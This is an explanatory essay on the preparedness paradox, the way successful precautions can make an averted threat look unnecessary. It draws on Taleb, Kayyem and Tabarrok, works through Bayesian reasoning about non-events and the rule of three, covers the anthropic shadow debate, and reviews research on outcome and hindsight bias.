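# The preparedness paradox: why successful safety work can look unnecessary in hindsight

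## What the preparedness paradox is

The preparedness paradox is the tendency for effective precautions to make the threat they averted look like it was never serious. People spend money or put up with inconvenience to prevent a disaster, and they succeed. Because no harm came, the money then looks wasted and the people who raised the alarm look foolish. The term appears mostly in writing about disaster planning and public health, but the pattern can occur wherever successful prevention leaves no visible result.

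In the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrates the paradox by imagining a legislator who pushes through a law requiring every airliner to have a bulletproof cockpit door that stays locked. The law takes effect on 10 September 2001 and prevents the attacks of 11 September. The doors are expensive for struggling airlines, and crews dislike them because they complicate the work. Nobody puts up a statue to the legislator, and his obituary doesn't mention the doors. The public, with help from the pilots, may well remove him from office for wasting money, and he dies thinking he did nothing useful. Taleb complains that everybody knows the world needs more prevention than treatment, but "few reward acts of prevention".

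Taleb's readers can see what the law would have prevented because they live in the world where cockpit doors had no such locks. The voters in his story have seen only a September without an attack. They are missing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the precaution. They can misjudge the legislator without being stupid or ungrateful, because they can't tell whether the locks prevented a massacre or made no difference.

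Even the readers' view is less certain than it seems. Taleb writes that the law would certainly have prevented the attacks, but a few pages earlier he concedes that with locked doors and fighter patrols in place "something else might have taken place", and that he does not know what. Hijackers who could not get into a cockpit might have chosen another method. The benefit of the doors is the harm of the real attacks minus the harm of whatever the attackers would have done instead, and nobody can know how large that second harm would have been.

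### Whether it worked and whether it was wise

The story also combines two questions that need separate answers, whether the doors worked and whether the law was a good decision. A decision can be judged ex ante, by what people knew when they made it, or ex post, by how things turned out.

Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a blog essay by a former technical-support worker, uses American football to explain the difference between the quality of a decision and its result. In Super Bowl XLIV, the New Orleans Saints opened the second half with an onside kick, a short kick that the kicking team tries to recover for itself. The play works about 60% of the time when the other side does not expect it. It worked, and commentators called the coach gutsy. If it had failed, they would probably have blamed him for losing the game, although the odds would have been the same. The essay adds that a result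 does teach something about the bet if it exposes a factor that the decision-maker failed to consider.

Taleb's law might do badly by the ex ante standard. He calls the premise lunacy, since the law imposes a high cost on a weak industry "just in case". By the ex post standard, if we know what would have happened without it, it is one of the best laws ever passed. Voters judge it ex post without knowing what it prevented, so they see waste. A precaution can also be wise ex ante but unnecessary ex post, like fire insurance on a house that never burns.

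### Four explanations for a disaster that did not come

A non-event is a disaster that someone warned about but that did not happen, whatever the reason. Non-events have four broad explanations, and each has different implications for what to do next.

When an expected disaster does not happen, preparation may have averted it. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, gives an example in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), a radio interview about her book. She says the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than the Fukushima plant, took a harder hit, and was struck by the same tsunami. Its staff had built and planned for a safe shutdown, and it did not melt down. Onagawa is unusually easy to see as an averted disaster because everyone saw the wave arrive and another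 plant on the same coast did melt down. Kayyem's brief account leaves out whatever else differed between the two sites, but most successful precautions lack even that limited comparison.

The predicted harm may also fail to occur because the alarm was false, meaning the feared mechanism was absent or far too weak to cause it. Quiet Babylon gives the example of an old joke about a tiger repellent sold in New York City, whose seller cites the lack of tigers as proof that it works. Supporters of a vaccination programme can correctly make the same argument about the lack of disease. Since the argument is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowledge about tigers and viruses.

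A real threat can also pass by luck. Kayyem describes an undersea earthquake some years after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Nobody knew whether a wave was coming, so the alarms went off and people ran to the hills. No wave came, though the evacuation had nothing to do with that. Kayyem still counts the episode as a success, because the evacuation would have greatly reduced the number of deaths if a wave had struck. That is a defensible judgment of the warning system based on what people knew at the time, but the outcome was still luck. Quiet Babylon gives a less flattering example, a colleague of the writer who used to drive home drunk. He called himself a careful driver and had never had an accident.

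It can be hard to tell luck from a false alarm, because when a predicted tsunami doesn't arrive, a critic can always say it was never going to. It helps to ask whether something that could cause the disaster was present. Undersea earthquakes are known to cause tsunamis, so a warning after one responds to a real danger, while a warning about wild tigers in Manhattan would not, since there are none there.

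The last possibility is that the disaster simply hasn't happened yet. According to Quiet Babylon, a friend's mother sat on a hospital committee in 2000 that planned for an influenza pandemic, down to the number of body bags. The committee thought a major outbreak was overdue because the previous one had come in the 1960s, though pandemics don't follow a schedule. Quiet Babylon imagines a tough-minded bureaucrat asking why the hospital was spending money on an event that never happened while patients needed treatment that day. An auditor reviewing the committee's record in 2005 would have found no benefit from its work. The swine flu pandemic came in 2009, and COVID-19 about a decade later.

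These explanations can all be partly true of the same event. Suppose forecasters warn a coastal town of a three-metre storm surge, and the town raises its sea wall from one metre to three. The water reaches two metres and the streets stay dry. The new wall prevented a flood, since two metres of water would have gone over the old one. The forecast was also a metre too high, half because of a faulty model and half because the storm happened to arrive at low tide. And if the sea is rising, a three-metre surge may still come in a few decades. A resident who says the forecasters exaggerated and one who says the wall saved the town are both right. Estimating how much each cause contributed is more useful than arguing over which resident is right, because the town may overbuild its next wall if it credits only the wall, or neglect this one if it blames only the forecast.

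### Where the name comes from

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. General Omar Bradley, then the US Army's Chief of Staff, used it in July 1949 before a congressional subcommittee on a toll crossing over San Francisco Bay. His paradox was about money, not about whether a war that failed to occur had ever been likely. A country that spends more on its forces than it can afford may bankrupt itself, but without enormous spending its army will not be ready when the country needs it. He seems to have taken the risk of bankruptcy as seriously as the risk of being unready, since Time reported that he told a Boston audience there was a limit to what the United States could invest in its own security. Other writers have since used the phrase for other puzzles. In 2017 the consulting firm Roland Berger applied it to aerospace and defence executives who felt ready for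 geopolitical shifts, which they could not control, but unready for changes in technology, where they had more influence.

The present sense spread with COVID-19. People were using the phrase "the paradox of preparation" by mid-March 2020, within days of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, and Kayyem's book *The Devil Never Sleeps* brought the idea to a wider audience two years later. She told NPR that the more people prepare, the less destruction there is, and "then everyone wonders, why the heck were we so prepared".

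She says her best example is the Year 2000 computer problem, where the repair effort "was actually successful because nothing happened". Taken literally, that treats the uneventful outcome as proof of success, which is no sounder than treating it as proof of a false alarm. Elsewhere in the interview she gives a better test, which is whether preparations led to less harm than there would otherwise have been. Her slip in wording is easy to make because the preparedness paradox, by definition, covers only precautions that worked. Anyone who calls a disputed non-event "a case of the preparedness paradox" has therefore already assumed that the precautions worked.

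The economist Alex Tabarrok coined a related term, the prophet's paradox, in a 2025 paper on pandemic policy. In his summary of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he attributes the poor COVID-19 response to ordinary political incentives: short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. The paradox partly explains the voters' role. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, Tabarrok notes that people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, and asks how much credit he would have received for missing it. He writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". He reports that one critic of the paper cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an exaggeration, without allowing for the treaty that followed them.

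Tabarrok's version focuses on the person who gave the warning rather than the threat, and it adds a claim about degree. But belief reduces the prophet's credit only if it leads people to act and the action works. If everyone believes the prophet and the remedy then fails, the prophet looks fully vindicated.

He also concludes that leaders who manage a threat well will seem to have overreacted and will find it harder to win support the next time. As evidence that governments have adapted to this, he cites the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry, which found that British planning had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease rather than preventing its spread. The finding fits his account but does not establish it, because planners who thought a pandemic virus was impossible to contain would have written the same plan regardless of how they expected voters to react.

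### Three ideas that people confuse with it

The prevention paradox, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced in the early 1980s, is the closest in name. Rose (1981), in *Strategy of prevention*, drew its lessons from heart disease. A measure can greatly benefit a population yet offer "little to each participating individual", as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes him. Seat belts, for example, save many lives across a country, but most people who wear them would have got home safely anyway. Rose's point is about how a benefit spreads over a population, and it would hold even if everybody understood that the measure worked. In ordinary use, people don't always keep the two terms distinct. Sydney University Press' *The paradox of prevention* uses its title phrase for the fact that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", and during COVID-19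 many people used Rose's term for public doubts about restrictions that had worked.

Risk compensation occurs when people who feel protected take more risks, which offsets some of the protection. For example, people can come to believe that the land behind a levee never floods and build houses there. Those houses increase the danger, whereas the preparedness paradox is a mistake about how large a danger used to be.

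A self-defeating forecast is a prediction that causes people to act in a way that stops it from coming true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He thought it happened only in human affairs, since a prediction about Halley's comet does not change its orbit. But the distinction depends on whether anyone can act on the forecast, and it is now slightly less clear for objects in space. Quiet Babylon quotes a head of Russia's space agency arguing for a system to deflect an asteroid.

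The preparedness paradox often begins with a self-defeating forecast, a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicted. The paradox arises when people later conclude that the warning was unnecessary. If the public understands that the warning worked, the forecast was still self-defeating, but there is no paradox.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, mentions the suicidal prophecy only as the mirror image of his subject, but his method of writing out rival causal sequences step by step suits it well. Applied to the town with the sea wall, and leaving mixtures aside, the averted disaster runs like this:

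1. Officials believe that a flood is coming.
2. They therefore raise the wall.
3. Because of the wall, the town stays dry.

The false alarm has an extra step at the start:

0. No flood is coming.
1. Officials believe that one is.
2. They therefore raise the wall.
3. Because of step 0, the town stays dry.

In both sequences, a resident sees a warning, a building project and dry streets. Biggs's method for telling them apart is to change the officials' belief and ask what would have happened. If the officials had expected no flood and left the wall as it was, the town would have flooded in the first sequence and stayed dry in the second. The preparedness paradox occurs when people have lived through the first sequence but think they lived through the second.

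## What a non-event can and cannot prove

It is easy on paper to change what the officials believed and follow the consequences, but nobody can do this in a real town. The officials raised the wall, one storm came, and the streets stayed dry. Nobody can send the same storm against the old wall to see whether the streets would have flooded.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. He was working with a model that he credited to another statistician, Donald Rubin. In Rubin's model each "unit" (a patient, a school pupil, a town) has two potential outcomes, one for each thing that might happen to it. If Y stands for flood damage, the effect of the wall on the town is

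Y(with the wall) − Y(without the wall)

and only one of those two terms ever becomes a fact. Suppose the storm did no damage with the wall in place and would have done $40 million of damage without it. The town's accounts will show the zero. They can't show the $40 million, because nobody ever lost it.

Doctors face the same gap with a single patient. In an example from a statistics textbook, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce lives for four years after the standard treatment but would have lived for only one after a new operation. Her doctors see only what happened after the treatment she received, so they can't know that their choice gave her three extra years.

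Holland adds that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. "The wall saved $40 million" is therefore incomplete until somebody says what the town would have done instead. The wall may have saved $40 million compared with doing nothing, but only $10 million compared with a night of sandbagging.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, but Holland describes two ways to learn about causes anyway. One is to assume that things stay the same unless somebody interferes. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. Holland points out that this confidence would vanish if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The other way is to compare averages between many treated units and many untreated ones, without trying to find the effect on any single unit. Both depend on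 assumptions that nobody can fully test.

The effect of a one-off precaution is hard to measure. A town's last storm season is a poor comparison for this one, and there may not be many similar towns to average over. Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the precaution, either by comparing places that prepared with places that didn't or by modelling, but they can't observe it.

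### How far a quiet outcome should change a belief

A non-event still provides some evidence about what would have happened without the safety work. We can calculate how much with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, using two numbers. Let r be the chance, judged beforehand, that disaster would have come without the work, and let e be the chance that the work averts a disaster that would otherwise have come.

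A quiet outcome can then arise in two ways. Disaster was on its way and the work stopped it, which has probability r × e. Or disaster was never going to come, which has probability 1 − r. (This assumes that the work can't itself cause the disaster.) The chance that the threat was real, given that nothing happened, is the share of the total that comes from successful work:

P(threat was real | non-event) = re / (re + 1 − r)

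The table gives the result for three starting beliefs and five levels of effectiveness.

| Belief beforehand (r) | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Suppose someone thought there was a 0.50 probability that the danger was real. If the work was very likely to succeed (e = 0.9), a quiet outcome should lower that probability only to 0.47. If the work was unlikely to succeed (e = 0.1), it should drop to 0.09. If nobody did anything useful, it should drop to zero, because a disaster that was coming would have happened.

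In these terms, the preparedness paradox is the mistake of assuming that safety work had no effect (e = 0) when it did. The person reasons that a real danger would have caused visible harm, which would be sound if nobody had raised the wall.

But the sceptic is partly right, because a non-event never makes the threat more likely to have been real. Belief in the threat falls in every column except the last, where the work was certain to succeed. A quiet outcome multiplies the odds that the threat was real by e, the probability that the work would succeed. Even odds become 9 to 10 when e is 0.9 and 1 to 10 when e is 0.1. Somebody who points to a quiet outcome after a half-hearted, badly run programme therefore has a strong argument that the danger was small.

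The opposite mistake is to set r = 1. Anyone who starts out certain that disaster was coming will conclude, for any e above zero, that the work prevented it. The seller of tiger repellent reasons this way, and so does an agency that counts each quiet year as another success. The formula doesn't support their conclusion, because their certainty comes from the assumption they started with.

Some advice on public communication comes close to this. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026), which uses Rose's term "prevention paradox" for the public's doubts, argues that only communication can resolve the problem, by presenting the absence of illness as a sign that the intervention succeeded and not as evidence against it. This is good advice when other evidence shows that the intervention worked, but it goes too far as a general rule, because the absence of illness is some evidence against the threat whenever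 e is less than 1. The same paper suggests that groups with a broad sense of solidarity tend to see the absence as a shared success, while divided groups are more likely to conclude that someone exaggerated the threat. If so, people are basing their interpretation on the views of those around them, since the absence of illness is the same in both cases.

The table also shows why a quiet outcome rarely ends an argument. Suppose one official put the probability that the danger was real at 0.9 and another put it at 0.1, and both accept that the work was effective, with e at 0.9. After the non-event, they should revise their estimates to 0.89 and 0.09, which leaves them about as far apart as before, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. If the disaster had struck anyway, both would agree that the danger was real.

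In practice nobody knows e exactly, so a non-event can partly support both the sceptic and the engineer. Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real and, independently, the work is equally likely to be good (e = 0.9) or poor (e = 0.1). After a non-event, the chance that the threat was real falls to 33%, as the sceptic would argue, while the chance that the work was good rises from 50% to 63%, which favours the engineer.

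### Quiet years and rare disasters

In the formula, a "real" threat means one that would have caused a disaster on this occasion. A genuine hazard that would have passed harmlessly by luck counts as not real, along with false alarms. This definition makes a large difference for rare disasters, because most genuine hazards cause no disaster in most years.

Suppose the fault under a city has a 50% chance of being active, and an active fault has a 10% chance of causing an earthquake in the next decade. Nobody prepares, so e is zero, and the decade passes without an earthquake. This proves that no earthquake was coming in that decade, but it lowers the chance that the fault is active only from 50% to 47%, because even an active fault would have stayed quiet nine times out of ten. The city would therefore be wrong to treat the quiet decade as proof that the fault is inactive.

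Longer records help less than people expect. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of twenty quiet years in a row is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. At an annual risk of 0.5%, it is about 0.90. A precaution that halves the risk from 1% to 0.5% is valuable, but the twenty-year record will most likely look the same either way. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only about 52% confident in the lower one after twenty quiet years. It would take more than 450 years without an event to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the lower rate.

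If no events occur in n independent trials, the risk in each trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any higher risk would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

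Doctors use the rule of three to temper each other's claims about safety. In 1995 keyhole surgery was booming, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for any series of more than 30 patients. Under the rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can claim a complication rate below about 3%, but not a rate of zero. The approximation is close. For 13,000 trials the rule gives 3/13,000, and *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the exact figure as 2.9954/13,000.

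Twenty quiet years fall short of the 30 trials recommended for the rule of three, but the rule's upper limit of 15% on the annual risk is still close to the exact figure of about 14%, at 95% confidence. A town would need about 300 quiet years to lower that limit to 1%.

Even that limit holds only if the trials are independent and the risk stays the same throughout, and disaster records often fail to meet these conditions. If the climate changed or the city grew during three quiet centuries, those years don't amount to 300 trials of today's risk. Precautions also restrict what the record can show. If the wall stood for the whole period, the record bounds only the risk of flooding with the wall. It contains no trials of the town without one, so 300 dry years are not evidence that the wall can safely be pulled down.

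When a record contains no events, an estimate of the risk depends heavily on knowledge from elsewhere. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper on the rule of three. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray, causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. A new agent has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. Under the rule of three, its risk could be up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The observed rate is zero, and neither figure looks sensible to act on.

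Winkler and his co-authors therefore start from what a radiologist might reasonably have believed beforehand, that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one and very probably less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. They also tried several "noninformative" starting beliefs, which are supposed to favour no particular answer. With so little data, these gave very different results. With only ten patients, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24%.

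Co-author Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had not yet given one. A false-alarm rate of zero would have made it certain that she had the disorder. The rule of three, used as a cautious upper limit on false alarms, put the chance at about 2%. The paper's own estimate, which drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, was 5%, so the cautious limit had understated the chance that she was ill.

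Disaster planners cannot determine how great a danger is from a clean record alone. An official who knows how storm surges form can justify a high estimate despite a clean record, and one who knows that the feared mechanism is absent can justify a low estimate.

### Was it real, did the work stop it, and was it worth the money?

Arguments about non-events often run these three questions together, but a small example shows how far apart the answers can be.

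A firm faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 this year and can halve that risk by spending 2. This reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, so the precaution is worth buying, with an expected net gain of 3.

Now imagine 1,000 such firms all buying it:

- 990 would have had no loss anyway
- 5 would have had a loss, and the precaution prevents it
- 5 have the loss in spite of the precaution

Together the firms spend 2,000 and avoid losses of 5,000, so each was right to buy the precaution, even though it changed the outcome in only 0.5% of cases. At the end of the year 995 firms have had no trouble, but 990 of them would have had none without the precaution either. At any one of the 995, the precaution almost certainly didn't avert a disaster. The chance that it did is about one in 200, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.01 and e = 0.5.

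An auditor who required each firm to show evidence of an averted disaster would cancel the precaution at almost all of them. The firms would save 2,000 but lose an extra 5,000 in an average year. Judging the purchase by the disaster-free year that followed is outcome bias, the habit of rating decisions by their results.

Conversely, proving that safety work prevented damage doesn't prove that it was worth the price. Suppose a town spends $60 million on a wall to stop a flood that was certain to do $40 million of damage and no other harm. The threat was real and the wall worked, but the town spent $20 million more than it saved.

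Whether to take a precaution depends on the size of the risk, but the decision may not need an exact figure. In the example, the precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 0.4%, because halving a 0.4% risk of losing 1,000 saves 2 on average, which is what the precaution costs. A firm unsure whether its risk is 1% or 0.5% should therefore buy it either way, even though it could never learn from its own records which figure is right. At 0.3%, the precaution saves only 1.5 on average and is a waste of money, although a firm that would be bankrupted by a loss of 1,000 has reason to pay more than the average saving.

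A salesman can also make the precaution look wise by inventing the 1% figure. A year without a loss won't expose him, because he and an honest adviser would both predict one. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 750 years without a loss to show from its own history that the risk was below 0.4%. Any challenge to his figure has to rely on other evidence, such as the loss rates of many similar firms or an account of how the loss is supposed to happen.

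### When only survivors keep records

Unlike the cases discussed so far, some disasters kill the people who would have reported them, which can make neglect look safer than it is.

Grace Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines two civilisations facing the same risk of asteroid impacts. Civilisation A invests heavily in detection and deflection. It occasionally deflects an approaching asteroid and concludes that its strategy works. Civilisation B spends nothing. As long as no asteroid comes, it also concludes that its strategy works, and when one does come, it is destroyed before it can revise that conclusion.

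If 1,000 civilisations neglect asteroid defence and each has a 1% chance per century of a fatal impact, about 366 will remain after 100 centuries. A visitor who polled the survivors would hear from every one of them that doing nothing had worked. The same bias applies when a colleague drives home drunk and boasts that he has never had an accident, because the people who can make that claim don't include drivers who died in one.

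Kind concludes that people should be highly sceptical of strategies that neglect extinction risks. This is plainly right as a warning against judging a strategy only by those who survived it. It is harder to say whether a single civilisation should also distrust its own long record of survival, a question philosophers and scientists have debated under the name "anthropic shadow".

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, introduced the term for catastrophes that can't appear in our past because we wouldn't be here if they had happened. Their simplest model has a catastrophe with probability P in some period, and a probability Q that humanity survives it. Given that humans are still here, the chance that the catastrophe occurred is

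PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is the same formula as the one for precautions, with P in place of r and Q in place of e. Luck in surviving takes the place of the safety work. The paper's example is a supervolcanic eruption with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, for which the formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09. The true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would expect to find in their past, and this factor is the measure of overconfidence used in the paper. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, the paper's conclusion is that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

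The bias affects only hazards that could have ended our lineage, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. These can include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. The bias doesn't affect estimates of the risk of colliding with a passing black hole, because astronomers can base them on the stars around us, which would exist whether or not we had survived.

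The most practical argument that Ćirković and his colleagues criticize is about particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that collider experiments must be safe because cosmic rays strike the Earth and Moon with more energy than any accelerator can reach, and both have survived for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and his colleagues reply that nobody could have observed anything except survival.

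### The objection that survival is evidence too

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this reply is mistaken. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he thinks the argument leaves out that survivors also know they have survived for a very long time, which is strong evidence that catastrophes are rare. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so the historical rate is a fair guide after all.

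This example shows the cancelling. Suppose humanity has survived 22 periods and finds traces of two supervolcanic eruptions, a rate of 1/11 per period. Each eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Should people estimate the true risk per period at 1/11, the rate in the record, or at 1/2, that rate multiplied by the factor of 5.5?

1. Surviving 22 periods is far more likely if the risk is 1/11. It favours that figure by about 79,000 to 1.
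2. Among worlds that did survive, finding as many as two eruptions is more likely if the risk is one half. That favours the higher figure by about 15 to 1.
3. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1.

Someone who tossed a coin 22 times and got two heads would have the same grounds for rejecting a fair coin. Thomas thinks Ćirković and his colleagues validly calculated what survivors should expect to find if they already knew the true risk. But survivors don't know the true risk and have to infer it from what they found, which requires step 1.

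The argument for the shadow owes much of its appeal to comparisons with ordinary sampling errors. Someone fishing with a net full of six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. Thomas replies that this is true only if the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If a careful designer made the net to catch every fish in the pond, big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their age, but he would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100. Thomas says that humanity's case is not exactly like either version of the diet study, so settling the matter requires a closer look at the evidence that survivors have.

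To test whether it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction, he adds a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She sees few eruptions in Earth's long geological record, and she can clearly count Earth's survival as evidence of a low risk. An Earthling has the same facts about eruptions and so should reach the same estimate.

The main question is whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. An earlier EA Forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and live, and now you must play again. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time. Players who switch survive about one time in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. A commenter on the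 post objected that observers should take their existence as given before they do any calculation, but players who did this would learn nothing from surviving the first round and would have no reason to keep the same gun.

The dispute isn't over. Thomas concedes that his conclusion rests on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. According to the forum post, the shadow does appear if there are very many inhabited planets and we count ourselves as a random draw only from observers at the same stage of history, though the post gives reasons to distrust such a specific choice of observers. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow against several objections and warns that Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck, which would make it more fragile than its history suggests. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument for a steady natural hazard, because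 the defenders need an extra assumption that makes survival uninformative, and the roulette case shows that this assumption can lead to very bad choices.

For some hazards the choice makes little practical difference. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used Earth's rather late formation in the history of the universe to seek a limit on cosmic disasters that would be free of the selection effect. They found that such disasters happen no more than once every 2.5 billion years on average, at 95% confidence. Thomas simply counts 13.7 billion years without one and applies the rule of three again, dividing by three to get a limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

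We can learn little from either method about dangers that people have only recently created. Ćirković and his colleagues acknowledge that deep history generally reveals little about man-made hazards. Thomas's defence of the historical record likewise depends on a long run of periods in which the danger was present. Billions of years without a nuclear war are no evidence that nuclear war is unlikely, because there were no people for nearly all of that time.

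## How people judge precautions after the event

People form an opinion about how large a danger was even when the record can't show it. A resident of the town with the sea wall, seeing that the streets stayed dry, could conclude in a few steps that the wall was never needed. She remembers the flood warning as less convincing than it seemed at the time, and she assumes that the old wall would have held. The new wall then seems like a waste of money, so she thinks less of the officials who ordered it and pays less attention to their next warning. Psychologists have studied most of these steps separately, in settings such as surgery, gambling and hurricanes, but hardly ever in cases where a precaution worked.

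### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates a list of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts both times. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

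Twenty students is a small sample, and many of them remembered their rating of the first version and repeated it for the second. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by giving the bypass case to 692 people online and showing each person only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large. It was 0.77 when the patient made the decision himself. Only 44 people thought the outcome should not count, and even among them the gap was 0.64.

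The effect looks reliable for this one scenario. But neither team included a group that rated the bypass without knowing how it ended, so we can't tell whether success raises a decision's rating or failure lowers it. If the bias comes mostly from failure lowering ratings, officials get little credit for precautions when nothing goes wrong.

Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, doesn't produce the preparedness paradox on its own and could even counteract it. If officials raise a flood wall and no flood follows, people who judge by results should admire them. The officials look bad only when people compare that result with what they imagine would have happened without the higher wall. If people imagine that the streets would have stayed dry anyway, the money seems wasted.

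In Baron and Hershey's third experiment, 40 students judged the choice of a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Taking the $200 is a bit like paying for a precaution, because he gives up $40 on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing. After choosing, he found out what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his cautious choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but at only 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

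When people take a precaution and no disaster follows, nobody finds out what would have happened without the precaution. People have to guess, and those who assume that nothing would have happened will presumably judge the precaution a worse choice than taking the risk.

### Remembering the danger as smaller

People may misjudge precautions because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read a different ending presented as true, so most of those students read something false. On average, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while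 those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different stories and about 370 students. All 24 reported endings seemed more likely to people who thought they had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. This barely helped, since the reported ending still gained 9.2 points.

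Fischhoff describes another study that is closer to the case of a non-event. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not. In the same way, a resident who gave the flood a 50% chance before the storm might later remember saying 40%.

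She may have good reason to lower her estimate of the danger now, as the formula for a rational update shows. Fischhoff also accepts that a judge who had seen several similar wars could properly learn from one more. But if she misremembers her estimate from before the storm as lower than it was, she will think the officials acted on a weak warning and blame them for a decision she supported at the time.

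Hindsight bias is probably real but fairly small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 27% of people, and in some conditions would change nobody's. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.35.

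Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures, one of them in 2025. Even if the original figures are accurate, a shift of about ten percentage points would not make a frightening threat seem trivial, since a 40% chance of a flood is still a good reason to build a wall.

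### Lucky escapes

People also draw the wrong lesson from near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because managers count a near miss as a success and then feel safer. Participants rated the manager of a mission saved by luck about as highly as the manager of one that succeeded without a near miss.

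Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. In a second experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group then took more risk.

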